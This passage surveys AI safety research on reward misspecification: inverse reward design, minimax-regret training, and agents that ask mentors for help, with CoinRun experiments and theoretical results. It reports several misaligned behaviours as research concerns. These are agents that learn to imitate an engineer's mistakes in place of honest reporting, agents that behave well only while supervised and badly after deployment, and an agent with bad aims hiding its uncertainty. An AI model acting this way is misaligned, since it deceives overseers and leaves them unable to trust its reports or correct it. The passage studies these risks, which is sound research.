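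A robot that is uncertain about the reward for crossing lava may still cross it, depending on how it plans. Suppose the plausible rewards for a lava tile are −2, 0 and 2, the short route crosses three such tiles, and the detour gives a reward of −1. The lava route has an average reward of 0 and a worst case of −6, so a robot that maximises average reward crosses the lava, while one that maximises worst-case reward takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning, which was more reliable in preliminary tests when they took the worst case separately at each step.

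"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world whose training map had no lava and whose test maps were 5% lava. In the hardest versions, the robot received 50 numbers describing each tile, and the designer had no category for lava. The method kept robots out of lava more often than following the written reward literally. All methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could label tiles only as dirt, grass or target. Robots that followed the written reward literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava tile for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to infer a linear reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are a non-linear function of the 50 numbers.

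Worst-case planning also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The original method assumes linear rewards and requires solving a planning problem during inference, which is hard in complex environments. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the restriction on the form of the true reward but still needs a prior over possible rewards and a practical way to update it.

When the method is combined with a level generator, the training environment $\tilde M$ used for the inference should include only levels the designer had in mind when she wrote the reward. If it included lava levels she never considered, the missing penalty would look like evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The generator could then measure regret under several plausible rewards and refer a level to the designer when the best route differs between them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave to future work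 methods that treat the true goal as uncertain on rare levels.

### Learning to imitate a fallible evaluator

Sometimes the reward comes from a person or another model that judges the agent's answers. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that labels code as correct or incorrect, while an engineer checks its labels. The agent could learn to report its own best guess about the code, or to predict what the engineer would say. They call an agent that predicts the engineer's judgment an evaluation simulator.

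The two main theorems cover different kinds of training data. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, honest reporting and imitation can earn the same reward. A training method that is indifferent between fully capable agents may then produce either behavior.

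A regret-maximising generator can move training from the second case to the first. Suppose it finds a program with a subtle bug that the engineer overlooks. An agent that reports the bug scores 0 and one that imitates the engineer scores 1, so the honest agent has the highest possible regret. The generator will favour such programs, and training on them will penalise honesty. Excluding every program the engineer might misjudge prevents this but leaves the goal ambiguous.

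"Fully capable" is a demanding condition because it means acting optimally under every distribution the theorem covers. A real agent may miss some of the engineer's habits, and no agent can learn to predict purely random slips. The second theorem also doesn't apply to training that uses information besides the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting such information from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings.

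### Good behaviour and internal aims

The minimax regret guarantee concerns only an agent's behaviour on levels. Two agents that take the same actions on every level have the same regret, even if their internal aims differ.

Plaut argues that an agent's true internal goal isn't directly observable and may not even be a coherent concept, so he asks instead whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. For instance, an agent might behave well only while people supervise it. If every level looks supervised, this agent can have zero regret and still behave badly after deployment. Adding levels that look unsupervised would help only if the agent couldn't tell them from real deployment and the developer could still score its behaviour correctly.

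### Asking for help

Plaut proposes training agents to recognise unfamiliar or uncertain situations and then ask for help or do something safe, such as waiting. He argues against constant supervision because it becomes impractical with many agents and because people may respond too slowly to check every action.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea in CoinRun (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024). Their agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. Whenever it asked for help, an expert agent trained on such random-coin levels chose its next action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the methods when they asked for help equally often.

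Five methods had the agent ask for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty. All five did better than no help, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Anomaly detectors did better, especially one that used the network's internal representation of the scene. Even this detector only matched asking at random moments, which clearly beat the first five methods.

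The researchers also trained policies directly on the test levels to find out how much better an agent could do at deciding when to ask. These did far better than every other method. One policy that received the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another received only the original agent's internal representation and asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. The researchers conclude that the original agent's network didn't represent the coin at all, which would explain why the agent didn't detect that the coin had moved.

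Plaut reports newer CoinRun tests in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level. Most of the more sophisticated detectors still did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help. In the two best methods, both simple, the agent asks either when its most likely action has a low probability or with a small fixed probability at every step. The second method works because an agent that misses the coin stays in the level longer. With a 1% chance per step, it asks within 50 steps in 39% of levels and within 500 steps in 99%. But Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help would often come too late.

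*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for deciding when to hand over control. The agent has no contact with experts during training.

### What theory says about asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies decisions in which some mistakes are irreparable. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent maximises the product of these chances. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds.

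Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an algorithm must keep asking for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The rate can fall towards zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of result to environments where actions have lasting effects. Its algorithm's total regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if the number of questions were the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 questions in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in the first million. The proofs assume that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations, which Trinh and colleagues' agent might fail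 to do if its network ignores the feature that matters.

Asking for help also depends on the mentor. The CoinRun expert had trained on the test levels, but a human mentor, like an evaluator, may misjudge an unfamiliar situation. Plaut also concedes that an agent with bad aims would probably hide its uncertainty. He intends asking for help as part of training an agent that is unsure of its objective and so has a reason to ask, not to catch an uncooperative one.

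### Combining help with minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe asking for help as complementary to their approach. Minimax regret can correct the agent's goal where the reward is right and the level space contains distinguishing levels, and the agent can ask for help in situations outside that space. A generator that moves the coin also forces the student to represent the coin, which could fix the weakness that Trinh and colleagues found.

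A developer could add asking for directions as an action during training. In the T-mazes with a hidden goal, an agent on its own can't get its largest regret below 1. If it can ask for directions with a reward penalty of 0.1, its largest regret falls to 0.1. This would also reduce regret stagnation, because the generator would gain much less from choosing T-mazes.

Neither group tested such a combination. A student that learns to ask in ambiguous mazes might still walk up to a yellow sponge without asking, because it never saw a yellow object in training that wasn't cheese.
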